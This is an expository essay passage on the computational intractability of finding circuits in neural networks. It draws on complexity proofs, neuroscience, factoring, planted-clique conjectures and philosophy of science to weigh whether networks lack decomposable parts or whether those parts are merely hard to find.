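The proof for necessary circuits uses the hitting set problem, which is the festival organiser's problem in another form. Each required skill has a set of volunteers who possess it, and the team must include at least one person from every set. The network has a unit for each volunteer and a unit for each skill. A skill unit fires only if the units of all the volunteers with that skill are present, and the output unit fires if any skill unit does. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain some skill unit and the units of all the volunteers with that skill. A set of volunteer units that overlaps with every such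 circuit corresponds to a team that covers all the skills.

The argument requires a rule excluding input and output units. Every sufficient circuit contains both, so without the rule either alone would be a necessary circuit. The formal definition omits this rule, but the proof deals only with hidden units.

A robustness query asks whether the network's answer stays the same no matter which k or fewer units are removed from a region the researcher has chosen. The local version is coNP-complete. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a certificate, here a set of k or fewer units whose removal changes the network's answer. Π₂ᵖ is the corresponding counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ. With depth and k as parameters, the local and global versions are each hard for W[1] or its counterpart. Robustness on a known input is tractable when the region is small. A region of 20 units has about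 a million subsets, and all of them can be tested however large the rest of the network is.

| Query | Local version | Global version | Hidden layers in the hard networks | Approximation that the proofs exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | 2 (local), 3 (global) | Arbitrarily close to the minimum |
| Number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard | 2 | Not applicable |
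| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of at most u units | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | 2 | Open |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open | – | Not applicable |
| Small set whose ablation changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | 3 | Every constant factor |
| Small set whose clamping changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | 1 | Every constant factor |
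| Small patched circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | 3 | Every constant factor |
| Small necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | 2 | Every constant factor |
| Robustness to the loss of k units | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | 3 | Fixed additive error |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Feasible | Open | – | Not applicable |
| Gnostic neurons | Feasible | Open | – | Not applicable |

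"Open" marks questions that Adolfi and colleagues left unsettled in 2025. "NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" means the difficulty lies somewhere between NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

The fourth row is the most interesting gap. Every network has a subset-minimal circuit, but these proofs don't determine whether finding one is feasible. Adding a size limit makes the problem hard, while requiring only quasi-minimality makes the local problem easy.

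Similar results exist for the problem of finding which input features are enough to determine a network's answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared multi-layer perceptrons with simpler models on such questions. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened the hardness result for finding the smallest such set of features, showing that it holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

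### What "inapproximable" excludes

A researcher rarely needs the smallest circuit. If the smallest has 30 units, one with 60 might explain the behaviour just as well, and might be easier to follow if the extra units make the organisation clearer. So it matters a great deal whether the proofs rule out only close approximations to the smallest circuit or looser ones too.

Adolfi and colleagues give most of the hard queries the same label in their overview table. The label covers five kinds of approximation, but what they prove differs from query to query.

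For sufficient circuits, the proofs rule out a polynomial-time approximation scheme. Such a scheme is a family of feasible procedures, one that gets within 10% of the minimum size, another within 1%, and so on for any percentage, though the running time may rise steeply as the percentage falls. This also rules out a feasible procedure with a fixed additive error. A procedure that always came within five units of the minimum would be within 1% whenever the smallest sufficient circuit had 500 units or more, and one could find any smaller circuit by trying every subset of fewer than 500 units.

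The proof does not rule out a feasible procedure that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the minimum size. The networks it uses are less than twice as large as the circuits it treats as their smallest, so returning the entire network would meet that limit. The smallest circuits in the networks built from CLIQUE are also easy to approximate. In the 12-unit example, keeping any three edge units and their vertices gives a sufficient circuit of at most 10 units, when the minimum is 8. For larger graphs, the same method always gives a circuit less than three times the minimum size.

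The proof also has a gap. It starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest vertices that include at least one end of every edge. The network contains units that output 1 when they receive no signal, and the proof assumes that each of these must stay connected, through other units, to a vertex unit. If deleting a unit only removes its signal, as in the definition of a sufficient circuit, one can delete all the vertex units in the local version and the network still outputs 1. Finding the smallest circuit then gives no information about vertex covers. The result therefore depends on an extra requirement that every unit in the circuit remain connected to the input. A different construction might avoid the extra requirement. The NP-hardness result is unaffected because it is proved by a reduction from CLIQUE.

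The proofs about ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits rule out much more. They show that no feasible procedure can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the minimum size on every network, unless P = NP in the case of necessary circuits or FPT = W[1] in the other three. For example, if the smallest set of units whose ablation changes the answer has five members, a factor of 2 would allow a set of up to 10, and a factor of 1,000 would allow up to 5,000. No feasible procedure can guarantee either factor on every network, under the same conditions. A factor that grows with the size of the network remains possible. For hitting set itself, repeatedly choosing the element that hits the most remaining sets gives an answer within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of sets, or roughly seven for 1,000 sets. This does not imply a similar guarantee for necessary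 circuits in general.

The robustness problem is to find the largest number of units that the network can lose, whichever units they are, without changing its answer. The proofs rule out efficiently estimating this number to within a fixed additive error, or even an error that grows more slowly than any power of the network's size, but they don't rule out an estimate within a constant factor. The overview table marks approximation of robustness as open, although the appendix contains the result on additive error.

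The last three kinds of approximation use probability or tolerate mistakes:

- The procedure is always fast and is wrong in only a small number of cases.
- The procedure is always fast and is right with high probability on each input.
- The procedure is always right and is fast with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues exclude all three for their hard problems, but they only sketch the proof, which relies on several further conjectures. The first kind limits the number of errors among all inputs of a given size, and the number of such inputs grows exponentially with size. A procedure that failed on 1% of them would make far too many errors to qualify, so excluding this kind does not exclude a method that is right 99% of the time.

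### Circuits in nervous systems

Neuroscientists faced the same question before interpretability researchers did. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asks how many experiments it would take to find out how an animal's neurons produce a particular behaviour. He assumes a very well-equipped experimenter, who has a complete map of the animal's neural connections, can record its neural activity, and can stimulate or silence any set of neurons. An agreed test determines whether the animal has performed the behaviour, such as correctly indicating that it has recognised a smell.

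Ramaswamy's definitions closely resemble the later ones for artificial networks. His degenerate circuit corresponds to a sufficient circuit, and his vital set to a necessary circuit. He poses six questions about them, including how to find the smallest degenerate circuit and how many minimal vital sets of a given size there are. He argues that nobody can claim a comprehensive understanding of the behaviour without being able to answer such questions quickly. This standard is demanding, since a mechanic can understand an engine very well without knowing the smallest set of parts that would keep it running.

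Ramaswamy shows by reduction from known hard problems that no general method can answer any of the six questions efficiently in every case unless P = NP. He says the result means that exponentially many experiments are needed, which is a stronger claim than NP-hardness supports. NP-hardness excludes polynomial time, but some running times lie between polynomial and exponential. It also applies to the total work, including the computation needed to plan and interpret the experiments, rather than to the number of experiments alone.

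His more practical point doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Even if each experiment took a second and the next began immediately, most animals would not live long enough for one experiment per neuron. A human being has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds. Cutting each experiment to a tenth of a second makes little difference. Researchers who study artificial networks largely escape this time limit, because they can copy the network and run it as often as their computers allow, but the computational limit still applies to them.

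A proof published in 2020 shows that finding minimal vital and degenerate sets is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and it contains both NP and Σ₂ᵖ. Nervous systems have loops, so activity can circulate for an exponentially long time before it settles, and predicting where it will end up can be PSPACE-hard even without the search for a circuit. A layered network has no loops and produces its answer in one pass, so the local search for a sufficient circuit is only NP-complete and the PSPACE result does not carry over to it.

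Adolfi and colleagues consider the earlier work on biological networks too abstract to inform the study of artificial ones, since it treats them as general graphs. Their own proofs share two limitations with that work. They are conditional, because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP or that FPT ≠ W[1]. They also concern the worst case, using networks with weights chosen by hand to encode a hard problem. Ramaswamy acknowledges this about his own results, but he finds it worrying that his hard circuits look simple, and he expects circuits that perform more complex computations to be at least as hard to understand. The proofs don't establish that, since a circuit can perform a complex computation and still have an orderly structure that makes its parts easy to find. They also don't show whether training produces networks of the hard kind.

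## Existing in principle and being findable in practice

On the intractability reading, a network can be decomposed in principle but not in practice. "In principle" can mean that a decomposition exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

The phrase can also mean that some procedure would find the answer if it ran for long enough, which is a stronger claim than saying that an answer exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure, even with unlimited time, can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. An answer exists in every case, because each program either stops or runs forever. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no procedure can solve every case of it.

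Circuit queries are always decidable. A network has finitely many units, so a computer can list every subset, test each one and stop at the end of the list. Even testing faithfulness on every possible input is a finite task, because numbers in a computer have limited precision and the number of possible inputs is therefore finite. With unlimited time, a researcher could always find a small circuit or establish that there is none, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

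This assumes that a computer can run the test. A computer can count units and compare outputs, but it can't check whether the parts have functions that can be described until someone specifies exactly what counts as a description. Without that specification, exhaustive search would produce a very long list of circuits for a person to read.

### What exhaustive search would cost

Each unit is either in a subset or out of it, so *n* units have 2ⁿ subsets. Suppose a computer tests a billion subsets per second:

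| Units | Subsets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | About 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

Every extra unit doubles the work, so faster hardware barely helps. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more units in the same time. Turning every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) into such a computer would add about 266 more units.

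A tight limit on the circuit's size helps more. A network of 1,000 units has about 166 million sets of three, which the same computer could test in a sixth of a second. Testing every set of ten would take it about eight million years.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that gaps this large should count as differences in kind. He compares them to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. One of his examples is a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Logicians already knew that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. Gödel asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can always answer that by trying every string of up to *n* symbols, but when *n* is 1,000 the universe would decay before it finished. Gödel saw that a machine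 needing only about *n* or *n*² steps could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The exhaustive search is possible in principle but useless in practice, and whether a fast machine could exist is essentially the question of whether P = NP.

These numbers don't rule out a fast method. Adolfi and colleagues warn that people often infer intractability from the size of the search space, and they give the minimum spanning tree problem as a counterexample. Suppose a company wants to connect 100 towns by cable as cheaply as possible and can lay a cable between any two. There are 10¹⁹⁶ ways to do this without a redundant link, far more than the number of subsets of 100 units. But the company only has to go through the 4,950 possible links from cheapest to most expensive, and lay each one unless its two towns are already connected. This works because any plan that omits the cheapest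 link between some group of towns and the rest must include another link between them that costs at least as much, and that can be swapped for the cheapest one without disconnecting any town or raising the total.

Sufficient circuits don't follow such a simple rule, because whether a unit helps depends on which other units are present, as with v₂ and v₃ in the six-unit network. This dependence alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, since a subtler shortcut could still exist. The NP-hardness proofs rule out a shortcut that is both fast and correct for every network, but only if P ≠ NP.

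Polynomial time is an imperfect guide to which algorithms are practical to run. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He still defends the polynomial standard, arguing that such cases are rare and that the standard rarely depends on details of the machine.

### Factoring as a model

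Whole numbers are a cleaner example of parts that exist but that nobody can find. Every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. The number 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can quickly check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime, but finding the factors of a large number is much harder.

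In February 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues set a record by factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two 125-digit primes. The computation took about 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. Multiplying the two primes to check the answer takes a tiny fraction of a second. RSA-240, ten digits shorter, had taken about 900 core-years a few months earlier. Numbers used to secure internet traffic commonly have 617 digits, and factoring one of those is far beyond any known method on ordinary computers.

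Mathematicians can also know that a number has factors without knowing what they are. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A few composite numbers pass this test, but since 2002 mathematicians have had a feasible test that is never wrong. So a mathematician can be certain that a 617-digit number has a decomposition but have no feasible way to find it.

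Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* units is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient test can do this for every network. Researchers may still know that a particular network has such a circuit, for example because they built the network to have one.

Factoring also differs from circuit queries in that, as Aaronson notes, there is strong evidence that it is not NP-complete. A list of a number's prime factors certifies the answer to any question about them, such as whether the number has a prime factor below 1,000, whether that answer is yes or no. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no" as well as for "yes", which most specialists doubt. So although a fast method for factoring would break a great deal of encryption, as far as anyone knows it would not help with finding circuits.

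Nobody has proved that factoring is hard on ordinary computers either. Trying every possible divisor takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The best known method is much faster, with an exponent that grows only as roughly the cube root of the number of digits, and a better one might be found. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. So "infeasible to factor" always means infeasible by known methods on a certain kind of computer.

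For NP-hard queries, the known gains from quantum computing are much smaller. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search method takes about the square root of the usual number of tests. At a billion tests per second, that would cut the search through the subsets of 100 units from 40 trillion years to about 13 days. With 1,000 units, it would still need about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ tests. Aaronson has proposed assuming that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because it covers quantum computers and anything else the laws of physics allow. The intractability reading needs an assumption like this if "no feasible procedure" is meant to cover future machines as well as future algorithms.

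### Three questions about a failed search

Aaronson suspects that many people who call artificial intelligence metaphysically impossible consider it only practically impossible, and have not thought through the difference. A researcher who says that a network "cannot" be decomposed may be confusing the two in the same way. One way to find out is to ask whether the claim would change with unlimited computing power, a better method on the same computers, or a different network.

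| Reading | Unlimited computing | A cleverer method, same computers | A different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The search ends without finding parts | Finds no parts, but might prove sooner that there are none | Might have parts |
| Method-limit | The search settles the matter, one way or the other | Might find parts | The same tools might succeed |
| Intractability | The search finds the parts | No feasible method finds them | Might have parts that are easy to find |

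An exhaustive search with unlimited computing power would distinguish the ontological reading from the intractability reading. Researchers can run that search on small networks, since a laptop can test every subset of 20 units. The intractability reading is therefore false of any network that small, however badly the usual tools perform on it. At 1,000 units, nobody can run the exhaustive search, and the two readings predict the same result for every search that anyone will complete.

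Asking whether a cleverer method would work separates the intractability reading from the method-limit reading. But for any network with a small circuit, there is a trivial, extremely fast program that prints the names of the circuit's units, and it is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what it should print. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a similar observation, that an efficient program for conversing like a person might exist even if finding it would take exponential resources. So the question has to be about methods that someone could arrive at without already having the answer. No experiment can try all of those, so the intractability reading needs support from a proof.

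Researchers can test their tools on a network deliberately built from obvious parts. If the tools fail to recover those parts, researchers have reason to blame the tools. If the tools succeed there and fail on the network of interest, some difference between the two networks contributes to the failure, but the result doesn't show whether the network of interest has no parts or has parts the tools can't find.

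The same questions show how modest the usual claim about factoring is. With unlimited computing, anyone could factor any 617-digit number, and if the number were even, 2 would be an obvious factor. No one knows whether a cleverer method would work on the hard cases, so even the standard example of an infeasible decomposition is a claim about present methods. That claim is very well supported, because for decades people have had strong motives to find a better method.

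### Opacity, emergence and limited beings

Philosophers of science have also discussed facts that are out of reach for practical reasons. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. His main example is a computer simulation, which runs through far more steps than any human could examine.

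The two definitions resemble the method-limit and intractability readings. Ordinary opacity holds at a particular time and can end when someone learns more, while essential opacity is supposed to be permanent. But Humphreys is concerned with the limited capacity of human beings. A computer can store and check every step of a simulation, whereas NP-hardness limits computers too. A researcher who had somehow examined every step of a network's calculation would still not know which units form its smallest sufficient circuit.

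Essential opacity also may not be permanent. Humphreys accepts that it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation. In that case, the obstacle was partly human nature and partly the lack of a method. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) reports Newman's objection that the opacity is not essential, since programmers might avoid it by constructing their software appropriately. In terms of the three questions, Newman proposes changing the system.

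Beisbart objects that Humphreys never explains which elements are relevant. A scientist can know them all if they are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each moment. Nobody can know every single addition, but it is unclear why anyone should need to. The integration verdict has the same weakness when it is given without specifying how large a part may be. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its results arise. By that standard, finding a small circuit might leave a network nearly as opaque as before.

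Humphreys would probably object to asking what unlimited computing would reveal. He calls the suggestion that a future computer might calculate everything in no time "a philosophical fantasy", and he points out that a weather model that takes a million years to run cannot predict anything. This is a good objection to treating unlimited computing as a reason for optimism. Here, though, the question is used only to sort claims by what would make them true, and Humphreys himself allows arguments, for some purposes, about what is possible in principle.

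His article contrasts this concern with practical limits with the work of Simon and Wimsatt, which he says tends to emphasise accommodating the limitations of human agents. The title of Wimsatt's 2007 book, *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, reflects a similar concern. If explanations are for limited beings, a decomposition that nobody can find explains nothing, and the intractability reading gives investigators a reason to look for a different kind of explanation. But limits on human memory and attention vary from person to person and shrink with better tools, while the limit in the intractability reading applies to every feasible procedure, whoever or whatever carries it out. That limit can also have a narrower effect, because worst-case hardness leaves room for a shortcut that usually works, which may be all that a limited being needs.

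Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence has less to do with human limits. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) describes it as an innocent form of emergence and lists connectionist modelling among the fields where it is common. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises his account as saying that a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's initial state and dynamics only by simulation. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau illustrates the idea with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a certain pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. The five cells give no obvious clue that this will happen, and the straightforward way to discover it is to run the game.

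Weak emergence and intractability both mean that a shortcut is missing, but the shortcuts would lead to different things. Simulation reliably reaches a weakly emergent state. It is slower than a shortcut would be, but it may still take little computation, as 1,103 steps do. Simulating a layered neural network takes a single run, which gives the output, but the search for a circuit remains. A network could therefore have outputs that nobody can predict without running it and still have parts that are easy to find.

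According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Bedau meant his account of weak emergence as a claim about the systems themselves, while critics such as Wilson object that a definition based on what one can derive is only about our knowledge. Complexity theory partly answers this kind of objection, because the number of steps a problem requires on a given type of machine is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) makes a similar point about explaining cognition by finding circuits, arguing that an "irreducible computational hardness" remains even after one removes many other obstacles. However, facts of this kind are about problems with infinitely many instances, while Bedau's critics and defenders are arguing about the states of individual systems.

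Aaronson's discussion of what it means to know a number comes closest to the intractability reading. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A theorem guarantees that there is a prime between any number greater than 1 and its double, so "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" describes exactly one number. A simple program would eventually print it, but nobody would say that we know this prime. According to Aaronson, this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but no efficient method that provably produces the next prime.

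"The smallest sufficient circuit in this network" is the same kind of description, once we add a rule for breaking ties. It always refers to a circuit, but it gives a researcher nothing to examine, and the circuit may not be small.

Aaronson's test for knowing a number depends on which efficient methods people have found and proved correct. A conjecture by Harald Cramér implies that the gaps between neighbouring primes are short enough that checking the candidates one by one would be efficient. If someone proved it, the next prime would count as known even before anyone computed it. The proof would not do the same for circuits, because an efficient method for finding them in every network would require P = NP.

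## Is it different from real integration?

The ontological and intractability readings can't both be true of the same network, because only on the intractability reading does the network have a sufficient circuit within the agreed size limit. To see how much this difference matters, we can compare two networks that are alike except that only one has such a circuit.

### A network with a hidden clique and one without

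Take 1,000 vertices and toss a fair coin for each of the 499,500 pairs, drawing an edge whenever it lands heads. The resulting random graph has about 249,750 edges. Make a second graph the same way, then pick 20 of its vertices at random and draw every missing edge among them, which adds about 95 edges. Those 20 vertices form a planted clique.

The first graph almost certainly has no clique of 20. It has about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 vertices, but the chance that all 190 pairs in a given set came up heads is one in 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. So the chance that the graph has a clique of 20 is about 2 in 10¹⁶. The largest clique in such a graph usually has 15 vertices.

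The CLIQUE construction, with k set to 20, turns each graph into a network of about 251,000 units that outputs 1 when at least 190 edge units are active. The network built from the graph with the planted clique has a sufficient circuit of 20 + 190 + 2 = 212 units, and the other network has none that small. If the size limit is 212 units, the ontological reading is true only of the second network.

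### The planted-clique conjecture

The planted clique is hard to detect from edge counts. It adds nine or ten edges to each of its vertices, but the number of edges per vertex already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16. It adds 95 edges to the whole graph, where the total has a standard deviation of about 350.

A larger clique would be easier to spot. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) gives two thresholds for a graph of *n* vertices. If the clique has fewer than about 2 log₂ *n* vertices, no algorithm can detect it, even with unlimited computing, because random graphs have cliques of that size anyway. If it has about √*n* or more, spectral algorithms, which analyse the whole table of connections, can detect it in polynomial time. For 1,000 vertices these formulas give about 20 and 32, though the lower figure is too high for graphs this small, since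 the largest clique in a random graph of 1,000 vertices usually has 15.

The planted-clique conjecture is that no feasible procedure detects cliques well below the upper threshold. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) traces the problem to Jerrum and Kučera, who posed it in the 1990s as a search for the hidden clique. Nobody has since found a polynomial-time method for cliques that small. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), much of the evidence that none exists comes from studying restricted families of algorithms, such as those that can access the graph only through statistics about it. This evidence is weaker than a proof about all algorithms, but the families include many of the methods people would try.

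*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) states a strong version of the conjecture. A perfect detector would answer yes for every graph with a planted clique and no for every graph without one, so its rates of "yes" on the two kinds of graph would differ by 1. The conjecture is that for some clique size below √*n*, the rates differ by at most 1/3 for every detector in a class that includes all polynomial-time ones and some slower ones.

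Anyone who could feasibly tell which of our two kinds of network had a small circuit could also tell the graphs apart. So if the planted-clique conjecture is true, no feasible procedure can reliably identify which kind has a small circuit, even for typical networks of these kinds. NP-hardness doesn't imply this, because it concerns the worst case. However, this conclusion requires a stronger assumption, since nobody has derived the conjecture from P ≠ NP.

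The conjecture is about how difficulty grows with the size of the graph, and 1,000 vertices are too few for it to matter. A computer can build up cliques one vertex at a time, dropping any set as soon as two of its members lack an edge. A random graph of this size has about 280 billion cliques of all sizes, so at a billion per second the computer would list them all in under five minutes. The intractability reading is therefore false for the 212-unit circuit. With a million vertices, the same method would have to list about 10⁴⁷ cliques. Better methods exist, but none is known to run in polynomial time.

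### How little the planted clique changes

Thirty vertices chosen without looking at the graph have 435 pairs between them, so about 217 edges, and they will nearly always have the 190 that the output unit needs. Those 30 vertex units, 190 of their edge units, the input and the output form a sufficient circuit of 222 units. This works in both networks and takes no searching. A researcher who would accept a circuit 5% above the minimum would not notice that one network had a hidden clique.

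Even the network without the clique very probably has a circuit of 213 units. A set of 21 vertices has 210 pairs, so it still has 190 edges if 20 are missing. In a random graph of 1,000 vertices, the expected number of 21-vertex sets with at least 190 edges is about 50 million. So the ontological reading is true of this network by a margin of one unit in 251,000.

Larger graphs don't widen the relative gap. An arbitrary set of vertices has to be about 1.4 times as large as a clique to have as many edges, but vertex units make up a smaller share of the circuit as the clique grows. Replacing each vertex unit with a chain of 100 units, all needed to pass the signal on, would widen the gap. The planted clique would then give a circuit of 2,192 units, and 30 arbitrary vertices would give one of 3,192.

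A more serious problem remains after this redesign, because the clique has no special role in how the full network works. The output unit receives about 250,000 equal signals and needs only 190 of them. Deleting all 20 of the clique's vertex units silences about 10,000 edge units, but the other 240,000 still produce the same answer. In the factoring example, 7 and 13 multiply to make 91, whereas the clique's units are one of a vast number of groups that would be enough to produce the network's answer.

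Both networks count edges and compare the count with a threshold, and we can describe what each unit does. Only one network contains a circuit of 212 units, but it would be odd to call either network more integrated than the other. A more convincing example would be a network in which a circuit performs most of the computation but is hard to find, and the CLIQUE construction doesn't provide one.

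The lack of a small circuit also doesn't make a network inexplicable. Povich and Craver note in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. In a regular network of simple nodes, for example, no nearly decomposable structure lies between the behaviour of the whole and the activities of individual nodes. They still count such a network as a mechanism because its behaviour depends on organised parts. They contrast this with ontic emergence, in which a system has properties that its parts and their organisation do not sufficiently explain. The ontological reading of the integration verdict is not a claim of ontic emergence.

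### What a researcher could show

Someone who finds the 212-unit circuit can prove it exists by listing its units, which anyone can check with a single run, but someone who believes that no such circuit exists has no comparable proof to offer. If every true claim that such a circuit doesn't exist had a short, checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which most specialists doubt.

Global faithfulness is even harder to establish. Even when a circuit is given, no efficient procedure can check in general that it agrees with the network on every input, unless P = NP.

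| Claim | Short evidence for it | Short evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has a locally faithful circuit of at most *u* units | The circuit | None in general |
| This circuit is globally faithful | None in general | An input on which the circuit and the network disagree |
| The network has a globally faithful circuit of at most *u* units | None in general | None in general |

"None in general" means that if such evidence existed in every case, NP would equal coNP. Particular cases can be much easier. Suppose each of the form checker's 100 checking units catches an error that no other unit catches. For each unit, take a form with only that error. Any circuit without the unit wrongly accepts that form, so 100 forms are enough to prove that every globally faithful circuit includes all the checking units. If the size limit is, say, 50 units, this is a short proof of the ontological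 reading for that network.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) finds the same asymmetry for a system's inputs rather than its internal units. When a compact circuit describes the system, checking that one input can be dropped without changing any decision is coNP-complete. Proving that it can't be dropped requires only two cases that differ in that input alone and require different decisions. In one example, a classifier reads digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks determined every answer. Across all 4.3 billion combinations of values, 15 were necessary, and a conflicting pair of inputs showed that each of the four extra blocks was needed. Simas could find which blocks were necessary without testing every combination because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions that each receive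 one answer.

The random graph has no such structure. One way to prove that a graph has no clique of 20 is to colour its vertices with 19 colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, since every vertex in a clique needs its own colour. But in a random graph of 1,000 vertices, the largest sets without any edges also have about 15 members, so a colouring needs more than 60 colours. The list of all 280 billion cliques would be a proof, but a long one.

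We could be nearly certain that the random graph had no clique only because we knew how it was made and could calculate the odds. Nobody has a comparable calculation for trained networks, so anyone who asserts the ontological reading of one has to search it exhaustively or argue from its particular structure, as with the form checker.

### Do surprising facts have short explanations?

Short proofs are not available in general, but a weaker kind of evidence might be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a conjecture about such evidence. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

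The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) applies this to reversible logic circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that always give different outputs for different inputs. "Circuit" here does not mean a subset of a network's units. Each circuit takes and returns 3*n* bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

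Suppose *n* is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its bits at random, each of those inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none would be about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has none, because it always turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

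The conjecture is that a feasible checking procedure exists with two properties. For every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short piece of text, called an advice string, makes the procedure accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

If the procedure had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because the coincidence can encode an arbitrary logical puzzle. ARC describes a reversible circuit that leaves its last *n* bits alone when the first *n* solve the puzzle, and flips them otherwise. It has the coincidence exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (The post's footnote gives this condition the wrong way round.)

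The 99% condition is much easier to satisfy, because the procedure only has to detect structure that might produce the coincidence. If a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the chance of the coincidence rises to about 37%. The procedure can accept a description of that structure even for circuits of this type that lack the coincidence. An "explanation" here is weaker than a proof, because it only gives a reason why the coincidence was not so unlikely.

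In the comments on the forum version, *A computational no coincidence principle*, one of the conjecture's proposers agrees that NP probably differs from coNP and says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC first studied a simpler setting, counting triangles in random graphs, where the corresponding statement was true but for a reason ARC found uninteresting.

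ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network's error is surprisingly low, far lower than a random network's. If surprising facts about computations always have explanations, the network's internal structure should contain an explanation of its success. That would count against the strongest version of the ontological reading, on which there is nothing to find. But ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, whether or not people can understand them. It could accept an advice string that mentioned every unit in the network, even if the string didn't decompose the network.

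The conjecture also guarantees only that the advice exists, not that anyone could feasibly find it. So it could be true even if no one could ever find the explanations of trained networks, which is close to the situation the intractability reading describes.

Gowers's principle is less useful for proving that a small circuit is absent. In the random-graph example, a clique of 20 would be an outrageous coincidence, but its absence would be expected. The principle gives no reason to think that an unsurprising fact has a short explanation.

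### Is hardness a symptom of dense interaction?

A defender of the ontological reading might reply that parts are hard to find because the system is integrated. Many NP-hard problems about graphs become easy when the graph has low treewidth, which measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph of 1,000 vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge has treewidth 999. When the treewidth is low, an algorithm can cut the graph into pieces that meet at only a few vertices, solve each piece for every possible state of those vertices, and combine the answers. On this view, an intractable network is one with too many interactions to cut up, and the intractability reading is the ontological one stated in computational terms.

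The networks built from random graphs fit this view, since their treewidth is close to 1,000. But Adolfi and colleagues do not prove that low treewidth makes circuit queries easy. They do not study treewidth as a parameter, and their closest result is for networks that are both shallow and narrow, which limits the total number of units as well as the interactions.

Low treewidth is not enough by itself. One example is a network with one input unit, six hidden units and two output units. When the input is 1, five of the hidden units add 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to a total, and the sixth subtracts 10. One output unit fires if the total is at least 10, and the other fires if it is at most 10. The full network's total is 20 − 10 = 10, so both fire.

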